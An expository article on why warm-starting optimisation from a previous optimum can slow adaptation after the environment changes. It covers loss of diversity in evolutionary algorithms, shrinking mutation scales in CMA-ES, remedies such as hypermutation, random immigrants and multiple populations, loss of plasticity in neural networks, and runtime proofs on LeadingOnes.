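# Why fine-tuning from a previous optimum can hinder exploration after the environment changes

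## Starting from an old solution after the problem changes

A warm start means starting a new optimisation problem from the solution to an earlier, related one. For example, a delivery firm that gains three customers overnight will usually adjust yesterday's routes instead of planning new ones. An engineer who receives a new batch of labelled photographs will usually continue training the existing image classifier. With neural networks, this is called fine-tuning. The alternative is a fresh start (also called a cold start or training from scratch), in which the search begins from random values.

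Starting from an old solution, known as a warm start, often saves time. But it can also keep the search close to an answer that no longer suits the problem, so that it adapts more slowly than a search from scratch would, or ends with a worse result. Researchers in evolutionary computation, where programs imitate mutation and selection to improve a set of candidate solutions, study this difficulty as part of dynamic optimisation. Deep learning researchers study it as the warm-start problem and as loss of plasticity, in which earlier training reduces a network's ability to learn from new data.

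The environment is whatever determines how good a solution is, such as a function to minimise, a body of training data, or a task with its rewards and physical rules. A solution is usually a list of numbers, such as the weights of a network, and the optimum is the best solution for the current environment. We can picture the possible solutions as points on a landscape, where height represents quality. Many landscapes have several local optima, which are points better than everything nearby but not the best overall. The basin of a local optimum is the surrounding region from which small improving steps lead to it. When the environment changes, the landscape changes shape, but the search is still at the old point. Exploration, which means trying solutions or actions whose value is not yet known, can then reveal a better solution.

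### How a search picks its next candidate

Gradient descent keeps a single solution θ. At each step, it computes the slope of the loss (the error to minimise) with respect to every parameter and moves θ slightly downhill. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η scales the step. Neural network training normally estimates the slope from a small batch of data at a time, which adds some noise, but each new solution still lies close to the previous one.

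Evolutionary algorithms don't need gradients, only a score, called fitness, for each member of a population, the set of candidates that the algorithm keeps or samples at one time. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds that matter most for neural networks. An evolution strategy (ES) keeps one central solution θ. Each generation, it scores many copies θ + σε, where ε is random Gaussian noise, and then moves the centre along the fitness-weighted sum of the perturbations. The mutation scale σ sets how far from the centre the copies land. A genetic algorithm (GA) instead keeps an archive of N individuals, mutates parents with noise of scale σ, and retains the fittest N of old and new together. Many versions also recombine two parents. Because a GA has no single centre, members of its population can sit in different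 basins, at least until selection has filled the archive with near-copies of one winner.

### Why a warm start should help

Starting from the old solution is easiest to justify on a convex problem, where the landscape is a single bowl. For example, the loss L(x) = ½(x − c)² has its optimum at c. Its slope at x is x − c, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the distance to the optimum by 10% at every step, and an initial distance D shrinks to 0.9ⁿD after n steps.

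Suppose the environment changes and the optimum moves from 0 to 1. A warm start from the old optimum begins at distance 1, while a fresh start might begin at distance 10. To come within 0.01 of the new optimum, the warm start needs ln(100)/ln(1/0.9) = 43.7 steps, which rounds up to 44, and the fresh start needs 66, so the warm start takes a third fewer steps. To come within a millionth, they need 132 and 153 steps. On this problem, starting ten times closer saves about 22 steps regardless of the precision required. That saving matters less as the target tightens, but starting closer never does any harm.

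Given a suitable learning rate, gradient descent shrinks the distance to the optimum by a constant factor at each step on any smooth, strongly convex function (a bowl whose curvature never drops below some positive amount). *A Simple yet Highly Accurate Prediction-Correction Algorithm for Time-Varying Optimization* (2025) uses this property to bound how far a method lags behind a moving optimum. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) describe warm-starting as widely used and highly successful on convex problems. In their own experiments, it did almost no harm to logistic regression, which is a convex model.

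The calculation relies on three assumptions. First, there is only one basin, so every starting point leads to the same optimum. Second, the steps do not depend on history, so a point reached after long work on the old problem improves as fast as a random point at the same distance. Third, the slope at any x points towards c, so the right direction can be found from anywhere.

Each of the known ways for a warm start to go wrong breaks at least one of these conditions. If the new landscape has several basins, the old solution may lie in the basin of a poor local optimum. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, explain the harm that abrupt task changes do to networks in this way. Even where every basin offers a perfect fit to the training data, the starting point can influence which fit the network reaches, and some fits do worse on unseen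 data. History matters when a trained network has lost plasticity, because its training steps then achieve less than those of a random network. Evolutionary algorithms lack information about places they do not sample. Nguyen, Yang and Branke (2012), in *Evolutionary dynamic optimization*, point out that a population cannot respond well to a change in a part of the landscape where it has no members, which is why losing diversity is harmful. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, likewise gets no evidence about actions it has stopped trying, even if it could still learn from them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) treats this inability to explore as a separate cause of failure from loss of plasticity.

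### Speed, final fit and unseen data

Whether a warm start works depends on how success is measured. One measure is adaptation time, the number of steps or evaluations a search needs after a change to reach a given level of performance. Another is final performance on the new training problem, however long the search took to reach it. When the problem is learning from examples, a third measure is performance on unseen data, which can be poor even when the fit to the training examples is perfect.

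Two invented learning curves show how a warm start can be better early in training but worse later. Suppose accuracy on the new problem after t steps is 80 − 20 × 0.9ᵗ per cent for the warm start and 90 − 80 × 0.9ᵗ per cent for the fresh start. Both close a tenth of the remaining distance to their ceiling at every step, but the warm start begins 50 points higher and has a ceiling 10 points lower.

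| Steps after the change | Warm start, accuracy (%) | Fresh start, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 68.2 | 42.8 |
| 10 | 73.0 | 62.1 |
| 17 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| 20 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| 30 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| 40 | 79.7 | 88.8 |

An adaptation time means little without its threshold, because the warm start leads only until the curves cross at step 17. With a threshold of 70%, the warm start adapts in 7 steps and the fresh start in 14. With a threshold of 85%, the fresh start takes 27 steps and the warm start never reaches that level.

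Evolutionary researchers have measures for the start, the end and the whole of such a curve. Nguyen and colleagues review several, including the best error before the next change, which covers only the end of the search, and the modified offline error, which averages the error of the best solution so far over the whole period since the change. A head start improves this average even if the search ends badly. In the example, the warm start has a mean accuracy of 75.1% over the first 40 steps, compared with 70.3% for the fresh start, although the warm start finishes 9 points behind.

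In deep learning the usual comparison is with a new network. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define loss of plasticity, in the simplest case, as

C = c(O(θ_old)) − c(O(θ_random)),

where O is the training procedure on the latest task, c is the loss on that task afterwards, θ_old is the network that earlier tasks have left behind and θ_random is a random initialisation. A positive C means that the past has done harm. The definition allows O to have a limited budget, and the budget can decide the sign: in the table, the warm start is ahead after ten steps of training and behind after thirty. Nisioti and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting two figures, the reward an agent earns on each task at the end of training on it and the reward it accumulates on the way, which also reflects how fast it recovers.

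Liu and Mou call a network's ability to fit new training data its trainability, and its ability to do well on unseen data its generalisability. A network that cannot fit the new data will seldom do well on unseen data either, but the reverse failure can occur alone. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) makes this point about networks that still update without carrying the gains over to new examples, and the warm-started networks of Ash and Adams trained quickly to a similar training accuracy yet did worse on held-out images. The difference in test performance between a warm-started and a freshly started model with the same final training data is the generalisation gap. (*Activation Function Design* uses that phrase for something else, the difference between a model's training and test performance.)

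Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks, is also distinct from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks after learning new ones. A network can have either problem without the other.

### Dynamic optimisation problems

In the evolutionary literature, Nguyen and colleagues define a dynamic optimisation problem in terms of a time-varying problem f_t, an algorithm G, and a period from t_begin to t_end. The problem is dynamic in that period if the fitness landscape that G uses to represent it changes during the period and G has to react by providing new optimal solutions. A time-varying problem that an algorithm solves entirely in advance does not meet the second condition, so it is static for that algorithm. The search has to be under way when the change comes, and its goal shifts from finding an optimum to tracking one.

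Researchers generally assume that the problem after a change resembles the one before. If it doesn't, restarting may be the only choice, according to Branke's 2005 tutorial *Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, which otherwise criticises restarting as too slow. *Detect and Act* (2026) adds that reinitialising can throw away valuable information. How much an old solution is worth depends on how large, abrupt and frequent the changes are, and on whether old environments recur.

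The size of a change is easiest to define in a bit-matching problem, where the solution is a string of zeros and ones that has to match a hidden target. *Comparison Patrols on Drifting Orders* (2026) uses changes of 1%, 5% and 20% of the target's bits. After a 5% change, a string that matched the old target perfectly still has 95% of its bits right, compared with about half for a random string. If half the bits change, the old solution is no better than a random one.

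In other landscapes, the new optimum may be far from the old one even after a small change. The Moving Peaks benchmark, which Branke helped to introduce, has several peaks that shift in height, width and position, and he notes that small continuous changes in the function can make the optimum jump. Suppose two distant peaks have heights of 50 and 49. If the taller one sinks by 2, the landscape has barely changed, but the best solution is now on the other peak.

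Liu and Mou varied how abruptly the environment changed while keeping the start and end points fixed. For image data, they trained networks on the blend (1 − α) × old image + α × new image and raised α from 0 to 1, either in one jump or in increments as small as 0.02. In a related experiment, they used handwritten digits and reassigned the labels at random for each task. After 20 tasks, accuracy had fallen markedly in networks trained with one-jump changes but remained near-perfect in those trained with increments of 0.02. Their explanation is that a small change moves the basin only slightly, so the current weights are still inside it and gradient descent can follow the minimum to its new position.

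They prove this for losses that change from f(x) to f(Wx), where the matrix W is close to the identity and the basin is smooth and strongly convex. This change moves the minimum without altering its depth, so the old basin remains as good as it was. The theorem therefore does not cover the case of the two peaks, in which a better basin appears elsewhere.

The frequency of changes determines how long a search has between them, which is 5,000 evaluations in *Comparison Patrols on Drifting Orders*. Frequent changes can help or hurt a warm start. If the environment in the table above changed every ten steps, the warm start would always be ahead and its lower ceiling would never matter. But old solutions may also need time before they help. *A Scalable Benchmark Test Suite for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) tests algorithms on problems that gain or lose whole objectives, and found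 that transferred solutions stayed useful provided the algorithm had enough generations to refine them. Larger jumps in the number of objectives lowered the scores of all four algorithms on many of the problems.

Remembering old solutions is useful if the problem returns to earlier states. Most of the benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues survey do return to earlier states, which favours algorithms that store and reuse old solutions. Branke warns that such a memory helps only when the optimum reappears at an old location, and that it does not solve the problem of a population's convergence. Nisioti and colleagues test problems without and with recurrence, using sequences of twenty tasks and two tasks that alternate ten times. When only two tasks alternate, a single network may be able to solve both, so staying close to the old solution can be the right response to the change.

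## Loss of diversity in a population centred on the old optimum

An evolutionary algorithm that has solved its problem usually ends with a population of near-copies of one solution, which hardly differ in their parameters or behaviour. This low diversity does little harm while the environment stays the same, because the remaining evaluations go into refining the best solution found. After a change, however, the population may have no member near the new optimum. In *The Diversity Paradox*, Whitacre and Atamas (2011) describe the general pattern that the further a population has converged, the more slowly it adapts when the objective function changes.

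### How selection removes variation

Variation disappears first through copying. Suppose a GA fills each new generation by repeatedly drawing two members at random and copying the fitter one, and one member out of 100 is better than all the rest. A draw copies one of the others only if both candidates are others, so if the others make up a share q of the population, their expected share in the next generation is about q². Ignoring mutation and recombination, copies of the best member grow from 1% of the population to 47% after six generations and 99% after nine.

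As copies of the winner spread, some gene values disappear from the population. For example, suppose the population consists of the strings 1100, 1010 and 1001, which all begin with 1. Recombination builds a child by taking each bit from one parent or the other, so over a few generations it can produce 1111 or 1000, but never a string that begins with 0. If the target changes to 0111, recombination can get the last three bits right but not the first.

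Bhattacharya (2015), in *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity*, presents Leung and colleagues' measure of this loss. For strings of length l, let δ be the number of positions at which the population still carries both values. Because the other l − δ positions have each lost a value, the algorithm can reach only 2^δ different strings without mutation. A population of 32-bit strings that still varies at five positions can reach 32 strings out of about 4.3 billion. When δ is zero, recombination only returns the parents.

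Mutation can bring a lost value back, but usually slowly. *Genetic Algorithms for Tracking Changing Environments* (Cobb and Grefenstette, 1993) describes an ordinary GA that has a baseline mutation rate of 0.001 and encodes each solution in 32 bits. If each bit flips independently at that rate, 97% of children carry no mutation. An improvement that requires three particular bits to flip together has about a one-in-a-billion chance per child. Flipping the bits one at a time is easier only if the intermediate strings survive, and selection tends to remove those that score worse than their parents.

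Populations of neural networks can converge in the same way. Nisioti and colleagues trained eight reinforcement learning agents by gradient descent as one population, and its diversity collapsed early.

Members with equal fitness can still have different genes. Biologists use the term cryptic genetic variation for genetic differences that have no visible effect in the usual environment but produce different traits in a new one. Whitacre and Atamas review an experiment on ribozymes (RNA molecules that act as enzymes) in which populations with this hidden variation adapted faster to a new substrate than populations without it. An algorithm can maintain such variation only if many different encodings of a solution perform equally well. If they do, a long period without change may even increase it.

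### Shrinking the mutation scale

Methods that adjust their own mutation scale can lose diversity even faster. The best known is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. As *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) explains, the matrix C stretches the cloud of samples along directions that have recently led to improvement, while σ sets its overall size. *Configuration Tuning for ISAC* (2026) gives the rule for changing σ after each generation:

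σ ← σ exp[(c/d)(‖p‖/χ − 1)].

Here p is a running record of the centre's recent moves, measured relative to the current spread, χ is the length p would have on average if the moves were random, and c and d are constants. On a long slope, successive moves point the same way, so p grows longer and σ increases. Around an optimum, the moves cancel out, so p becomes short and σ decreases. For example, if c/d is 0.3 and the length of p stays at χ/2, σ falls by 14% per generation and reaches a twentieth of its starting value after 20 generations.

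This is the right behaviour on a fixed problem, since a search with large steps would keep jumping past the optimum. However, according to *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), the distance a population moves in a given direction is the selection gradient multiplied by the variance in that direction. Lost variance therefore slows all later movement until mutation restores it. The paper credits CMA-ES with avoiding this collapse by maintaining enough variance. That is fair while there is still a slope to climb, but at an optimum the rule above reduces the variance by design, and a search that continues from there starts with a small σ.

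### Distant basins and nearby peaks

Yazdani and Yao's 2021 tutorial, *Evolutionary Continuous Dynamic Optimization*, distinguishes global from local diversity loss. When global diversity is lost, the population has no members in other basins, so it cannot find the best solution if that solution now lies in one of those basins. Local diversity loss leaves the members around one peak so close together that they track it poorly when it moves.

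A one-dimensional example shows how much the spread of the samples matters. Suppose the old optimum is at 0 and the search draws Gaussian samples around it. After the change, the basin of the new optimum is either the interval from 4 to 6, which is far from the old solution, or the interval from −0.5 to 1.5, which contains it. The table gives the probability that a single sample lands in each interval, with uniform sampling between −10 and 10 for comparison.

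| How the search samples | Distant basin, 4 to 6 | Nearby basin, −0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 6 in 10¹⁶ | 0.84 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2.5 | 0.047 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 0.097 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With σ = 0.5, the near edge of the distant basin is eight standard deviations from the centre. The search would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ samples on average to hit the basin once, or fifty years at a million evaluations per second, whereas uniform sampling would need ten samples on average. But if the basin has barely moved, the converged population hits it more than eight times as often as uniform sampling does. No single value of σ is best for both cases, because concentrating the population helps after a small change and hurts after a large one.

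The advantage of uniform sampling also depends on having few parameters. If ten parameters must each fall within an interval like those in the table, a uniform sample succeeds once in ten billion tries. The converged population still lands in the nearby basin with probability 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.17.

A population with little spread can be slow to reach the new optimum even when it is already in the right basin. Suppose σ has shrunk to 0.01 and the optimum moves from 0 to 0.5, in the middle of the nearby basin. Almost every sample is in the correct basin, but the optimum is 50 standard deviations away. On a steady slope, keeping the better half of a large Gaussian sample moves its mean by about 0.8σ per generation. At this spread, the centre needs about 60 generations to reach the optimum, compared with six or seven if σ were 0.1. A method that can increase σ will shorten the delay, but only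 after it has taken enough steps in a consistent direction.

### When every perturbed copy scores the same

An evolution strategy with a fixed σ can stop moving altogether. If F_i is the score of the perturbed copy θ + σε_i and there are n copies, a common version updates the centre by

θ ← θ + (η/nσ) Σ (F_i − F̄) ε_i,

where F̄ is the mean score of the generation and η is the learning rate. Subtracting the mean makes copies with above-average scores attract the centre and copies with below-average scores repel it. If all copies have the same score, every F_i − F̄ is zero and so is the whole sum. The centre stays exactly where it was, whether the common score is excellent or terrible.

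Suppose the new environment awards 1 point to any solution between 4 and 6 and 0 to all others. With the centre at 0, σ = 0.5 and 100 copies per generation, the chance that at least one copy scores a point in a given generation is about 6 in 10¹⁴. In practice, every copy scores 0 in every generation, so the distribution is never updated. With σ = 2.5, between four and five copies score a point in an average generation, and at least one does in 99% of generations. These copies all have positive perturbations, so the centre starts to move towards the rewarded range.

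The update is also zero in a control task if every perturbed controller fails equally badly. Novelty search, which rewards unfamiliar behaviour instead of high scores, could still tell the controllers apart. If the strategy does not subtract the mean score, equal non-zero scores multiply random noise, and the centre drifts randomly. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so ties give it no useful information either. *Refined CMA-ES for CEC 2026 Bound-Constrained Single-Objective Optimization* (2026) lists a "flat-land escape" among the mechanisms that developers have added to the standard algorithm. This mechanism typically enlarges σ when many candidates tie.

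The search can also get stuck when the copies' scores differ. If the old peak survives as a local optimum, the differences in score among the copies around it pull the centre back to that peak.

### Raising mutation after a change

The most direct way to restore diversity is to increase the mutation rate after the environment changes. Cobb proposed this in 1990 as triggered hypermutation. The algorithm normally mutates at a low rate and tracks its best score, averaged over recent generations. When this average falls, it switches to a much higher rate until performance recovers. Because the population is still centred on the old solution, the extra mutants land around it, which suits an optimum that has moved a moderate distance.

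Grefenstette's random immigrants method, from 1992, replaces a fixed fraction of the population with random individuals in every generation, whether or not a change has been detected, and mutates the rest at the usual low rate. If ten immigrants arrive per generation in the one-dimensional example, the probability that at least one lands in the distant basin is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Cobb and Grefenstette compared both repairs with an ordinary GA whose mutation rate they kept high throughout. They used populations of 100 on a two-dimensional landscape with 14 hills, the tallest of which was always 60 high. In one set of tests all the hills moved steadily, in another the tallest hill jumped to a random place every 20 generations, and in a third the landscape alternated with another that had 20 hills. They repeated the selected settings 35 times.

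When the hills moved steadily, constant high mutation and hypermutation both tracked the optimum better than random immigrants. When the tallest hill jumped, all three performed about equally well, though hypermutation was less consistent. When the landscapes alternated, random immigrants tracked the optimum best and recovered fastest, because most of the population kept its useful gene values while a small share explored.

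The best settings for each method depended on the kind of change. The best hypermutation rate was 0.01 in a fixed landscape, 0.20 for moving hills and 0.40 for the jumping hill. The best share of immigrants was 40% for moving or jumping hills, but 5% to 10% when the landscapes alternated. Someone who does not know what kind of change is coming therefore cannot choose the best settings in advance. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem for mutation size, which limits the algorithm to local search if it is too small and makes the search random if it is too large.

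Hypermutation also depends on its trigger. A fall in the best score can show that the old peak has sunk or moved, but the score doesn't fall if a better peak rises elsewhere while the old one stays the same. The trigger also sometimes fired in the fixed landscape, where hypermutation disrupted the population needlessly.

Random immigrants avoid that dependence, but with a replacement rate of 40%, they take up 40 of every 100 evaluations even if nothing has changed for a thousand generations. Most immigrants also do not survive. An immigrant may land on the lower slope of a peak with height 50 and score 30, while residents sit on top of an old peak with height 48. Selection then discards the immigrant before its descendants can climb the higher peak.

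Some methods use immigrants that are less random. Yang's *Genetic Algorithms with Elitism-Based Immigrants for Changing Optimization Problems* creates them by mutating the best individual of the previous generation. Because they resemble that individual, they start with high scores if the environment has changed only slightly, but they also stay near the old optimum and add little global diversity.

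### Restarting part of the population

A partial restart keeps some of the old solutions and randomises the rest. Yazdani and Yao list several versions, including one that randomises a set number of the worst individuals after each change and another that divides the population into groups and randomises all but the best member of each. Choosing how much to keep means guessing how similar the new environment is to the old one. Full restarts, partial restarts and injecting strong variation can all lose useful information, according to *Clustering-based Transfer Learning for Dynamic Multimodal MultiObjective Evolutionary Algorithm* (2025).

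*On the use of evolutionary optimization for the dynamic chance constrained open-pit* (2026) studies mine scheduling when the resources available in some periods change during the search, so previously valid schedules may break the new limits. The algorithm first rescores the whole population, but this is often not enough if the population has converged on schedules that are now poor or invalid. It then repairs up to 20% of the population with a hypermutation operator and replaces up to another 20% with random valid schedules. Repair preserves much of an old schedule, and the random schedules restore some global diversity.

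### Remembering old solutions

If the search has visited a distant basin before, a memory of past solutions lets it return there with less computation. If a stored solution lies at 5, retrieving it immediately puts a member in the basin from 4 to 6, which a population with σ = 0.5 around 0 would practically never find.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish explicit memory, a separate archive of good solutions, from implicit memory within the individuals. In the implicit form, each individual carries two values for every gene, as animals with paired chromosomes do, and a dominance rule determines which one takes effect. Changing the rule can bring back a value that selection has not acted on for many generations. An explicit archive needs rules for what to store and what to delete. Some designs delete the oldest entry, and others delete the one that adds least to the archive's diversity.

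Keeping old entries takes space and upkeep. It also takes evaluations to score them again, since their fitness was recorded in an earlier environment.

### Keeping several populations

An algorithm with several populations can track several basins at once. In the earlier example of two distant peaks with heights of 50 and 49, the taller peak sinks by 2, which leaves a single converged population on the wrong peak. If a second population was already on the other peak, the algorithm only has to re-evaluate its members to find that it already has the new best solution. Separate populations also mean that a weak solution in a promising basin no longer has to compete with solutions on the old peak.

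Without further rules, however, all the populations might converge on the same peak. Blackwell and Branke's mQSO illustrates the usual remedies. It is a particle swarm method, in which each candidate has a velocity and moves towards good positions that it and its population have found. *A survey of multi-population optimization algorithms for tracking the moving optimum* (Yazdani, Yazdani and colleagues, 2024) describes how mQSO controls diversity both between and within populations. If the best positions of two populations come within a set distance of each other, an exclusion rule scatters the worse population across the search space. An anti-convergence rule, added later, also scatters the worst population once all of them have converged, so that exploration continues. To preserve diversity within each population, mQSO places some candidates at random within a small radius of the population's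 best position, so that if the peak moves, a few are already on the side it moves towards.

Exclusion can wrongly displace a group when two real peaks lie close together. Du Plessis and Engelbrecht's version therefore evaluates the midpoint between two overlapping groups. If the midpoint is worse than both groups' best positions, a valley separates them, and the algorithm leaves both groups in place.

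The main drawback of using several populations is that each gets fewer evaluations. With 5,000 evaluations between changes, ten populations that share them equally get 500 each. Later methods reduce this problem by giving more evaluations to the better populations or by temporarily stopping those that have converged. This helps with refinement but brings back some of the original risk if the next optimum is in a neglected basin.

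### Widening the search around the old centre

A warm start can also keep the location of the old solution and discard its narrow spread. Nomura, Watanabe and colleagues (2020), in *Warm Starting CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization*, developed such a method for choosing the settings of machine learning models, where each evaluation involves training a model. It takes the best fraction γ of the solutions already scored on the old problem, K solutions in all, and starts CMA-ES on the new problem with

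m = (1/K) Σ x_i and Σ₀ = α²I + (1/K) Σ (x_i − m)(x_i − m)ᵀ,

where m is the initial mean, Σ₀ is the initial covariance and I is the identity matrix. The second term of the covariance reproduces the spread of the good old solutions. The first term sets a minimum, so even if all K solutions are identical, the new search has a standard deviation of α in every direction. In their experiments, α was 0.1 and each parameter ranged from 0 to 1.

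Nomura and colleagues compared this wider starting distribution with continuing from the final mean and covariance of a CMA-ES run on the old problem. They used two test functions in two dimensions, a round bowl and a stretched, rotated one. The new optimum was in the middle of the range of old optima they tried. Continuing from the old run worked best when the two problems were identical, but it performed drastically worse once the optimum moved. The wider start lost much less performance.

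The failure comes entirely from the inherited spread, because both functions have only one basin and the search cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. On the simple bowl in the previous section, starting closer never harmed gradient descent. A warm start for CMA-ES also passes on a step size, and the harm from a wrong step size can outweigh the benefit of a closer start. If the optimum moves by 0.2 along one axis, it is two standard deviations away for a search with a spread of 0.1, but 200 for one that has converged to a spread of 0.001.

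The wider start also has drawbacks. If the optimum has not moved, the search has to narrow again, and if the old problem is too different, the old centre is a poor place to begin. Nomura and colleagues define similarity by comparing the new problem's region of good solutions with both the old problem's region and a standard starting distribution that uses no prior knowledge. A warm start should help when the old region is the closer match. When similarity was low, their method could do worse than ordinary CMA-ES.

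On practical tuning tasks, the similarity was usually high enough. Nomura and colleagues scored 100 random settings on an earlier task, such as training on a tenth of the data or on a different image dataset, and used the results to warm-start the search. It then found better settings than ordinary CMA-ES within about 25 to 30 evaluations. The Python library presented in *cmaes* (2024) includes the method. However, measuring similarity requires knowing where the good solutions to the new problem are, and the search is run to find them. Nomura and colleagues conclude that the method still needs a way to detect a mismatch automatically and return to an ordinary start.

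### How diversity slows convergence

All of these repairs take effort away from improving the current best solution. Whitacre and Atamas object that enforcing diversity limits how fast and how far a population can adapt to its current problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn that constantly maintaining diversity can slow or divert the search, and is less effective when the optimum moves only slightly.

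Diversity can also make recombination less useful. Bhattacharya points out that parents near two different peaks tend to have children between those peaks. If one parent is at 0 and the other at 5, a child that averages them lands at 2.5, outside both the old basin and the distant new one. Parents that share a peak avoid this problem, so a spread-out population may need separate groups before it can refine its solutions efficiently.

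How much maintaining diversity harms the search depends on how the environment changes. In the fixed landscape, Cobb and Grefenstette still got high best scores from all three methods with modest settings, although constant mutation and random immigrants lowered the population's average score. When the hills moved steadily, random immigrants also did worse at tracking the best solution. Nguyen and colleagues find that maintaining diversity works well when changes are severe, and also when they are rare enough for the population to converge despite the added diversity.

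Random immigrants use a fixed share of the evaluations, whereas missing a distant basin can waste all of them, as the example with σ = 0.5 shows. If large changes are possible, it is therefore worth permanently maintaining a small amount of diversity, at least in a space with few enough dimensions for random samples to land somewhere useful. If every change is small, the same evaluations would help more close to the old optimum.

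### Methods that need no signal of a change

Many repairs begin only after the algorithm detects a change. The usual test is to re-score a few known solutions and see whether their values differ. Nguyen and colleagues note that this uses extra evaluations, can miss a change that affects only part of the landscape, and gives false alarms if the scores are noisy. Watching for a fall in performance needs no extra evaluations but isn't guaranteed to detect the change.

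Signorelli and Yaman (2025), in *A Perturbation and Speciation-Based Algorithm for Dynamic Optimization Uninformed of Change*, present PSPSO, a particle swarm method that does not try to detect changes in the environment. It starts with ten groups of seven candidates. It stops updating a group that has converged, unless that group holds the best solution overall, and removes the worse of two groups that overlap. In every iteration it also adds noise to the velocities of one randomly chosen group, which may be a stopped one. When fewer than 70% of the original number of candidates remain active, it keeps the best member of each stopped group, fills the empty places with random candidates and forms new groups. A drop in the number of active candidates therefore triggers new exploration, whether or not the environment has changed.

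They tested PSPSO on twelve versions of a moving-peaks benchmark. The table shows its average error over the whole search (lower is better) for the five versions on which they also tested it without the random perturbation. The last column gives results for SPSO_AP_AD, a strong competitor that receives a signal at every change.

| Benchmark version | PSPSO | PSPSO without perturbation | SPSO_AP_AD, told of changes |
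|---|---|---|---|
| 5 peaks | 1.63 | 14.09 | 1.44 |
| 25 peaks | 4.13 | 14.96 | 1.67 |
| A change every 500 evaluations | 5.41 | 14.21 | 5.38 |
| 20 dimensions | 20.82 | 128.95 | 28.80 |
| Large shifts | 4.64 | 31.89 | 4.13 |

The perturbation reduced the error by more than 60% in every case. PSPSO matched the competitor that receives a signal when the environment changes if changes were frequent, and beat it in 20 dimensions, but had more than twice its error with 25 peaks. Among the methods without a signal, PSPSO was ahead or practically level on all twelve versions. In these tests, the signal is therefore most useful when there are many peaks, while random perturbation makes up for most of the missing information when there are only a few.

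*Detect and Act* replaces the fixed rules with a trained neural network. At each step the network receives a description of the state of the search and sets the evolutionary algorithm's control parameters, so it has to detect and respond to changes without an outside signal. The network must first be trained on other dynamic problems, which PSPSO does not require, but it can then handle problems that were not in its training set.

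## Proofs that a nearby starting point may save no time

The populations in the previous section adapt slowly because they stay too close to the old solution. A search can also fail by losing the old solution before benefiting from it. *Fast Re-Optimization via Structural Diversity* (Doerr, Doerr and Neumann, 2019) proves that this can happen even when the old solution is one bit away from the new optimum.

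The main example is LeadingOnes, a standard test problem in which a string of n bits must match a hidden target. The score is the number of correct bits before the first wrong one. If the target is 11111111, the string 11011111 scores only 2, although seven of its eight bits are correct.

The algorithm is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child. At each step it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with this child if the child's score is no worse. Starting from a random string, it needs on the order of n² evaluations to solve LeadingOnes.

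If one randomly chosen bit of the target changes after the algorithm has found it, the old solution still has n − 1 correct bits, but the expected time to find the new target is again of order n². About half the time, the change leaves the old solution with a score of at most n/2. The proof shows that from any string with such a score, the algorithm takes more than n²/16 evaluations with a probability of at least about 1/e, or 37%.

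### How the correct bits decay

If the wrong bit is at position i, the old solution scores i − 1. The algorithm rejects any child that flips one of the first i − 1 bits, because its score is lower, and accepts every other child. An accepted child has bit i flipped with probability 1/n, so it takes n accepted mutations on average to correct the wrong bit. Until then, the bits after position i (the tail) have no effect on the score, so mutation flips them at random and selection does not restore them.

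For any one bit in the tail, let d be the probability that it is correct minus the probability that it is wrong. At first d = 1. Each accepted mutation flips the bit with probability 1/n, so d becomes

(1 − 1/n)d − (1/n)d = (1 − 2/n)d.

After t accepted mutations, d is therefore (1 − 2/n)ᵗ, and the probability that the bit is wrong is

½ − ½(1 − 2/n)ᵗ.

When t = n and n is large, (1 − 2/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻², or 0.135, so the bit is wrong with probability 0.43.

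The wait for the wrong bit is often shorter than n mutations and sometimes much longer. Since it ends at each accepted mutation with probability 1/n, the average value of d at the end of the wait is

Σ (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ᵗ⁻¹(1 − 2/n)ᵗ = (1 − 2/n)/(3 − 2/n),

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For large n this is 1/3, so on average a third of the tail is wrong. With 1,000 bits and a change to the first one, the algorithm corrects one error and introduces about 333 others.

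The algorithm then has to correct these errors one at a time from the left, and each correction takes at least n evaluations on average. Meanwhile, the bits further right continue to decay until they are as likely to be wrong as right, like those of a random string.

This also gives an estimate of how much time the warm start saves. If the first f bits are correct, a mutation leaves them all unchanged with a probability of about e^(−f/n), so correcting the next bit takes about n·e^(f/n) evaluations. From a random start, about half of all bits need correcting, so the total is about ½(e − 1)n², or 0.86n². After a change at position i, only the bits beyond i have decayed, and the total is about ½(e − e^(i/n))n². For n = 1,000, that is about 860,000 evaluations if the first bit changes, the same as from a random start. If bit 500 changes, it is about 535,000, and the average over all positions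 is 500,000. A warm start therefore saves about 42% on average, but the time still grows as n², and almost nothing is saved when the change comes early in the string.

Raising the mutation rate does not help here, though it can help a population that has converged on an old peak. A higher rate shortens the wait for the wrong bit to flip, but it also speeds up the tail's decay by the same factor, so about a third of the tail is still wrong when the wait ends.

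### Storing solutions near the old one

Doerr and colleagues propose a repair that uses a form of diversity to keep the search close to the old solution. Their algorithm stores the old solution, the best solution found at each Hamming distance (number of differing positions) from it up to a radius γ, the best found beyond that radius, and the best overall. In each step, it mutates the best overall with probability ½, and otherwise mutates one of the others, chosen at random.

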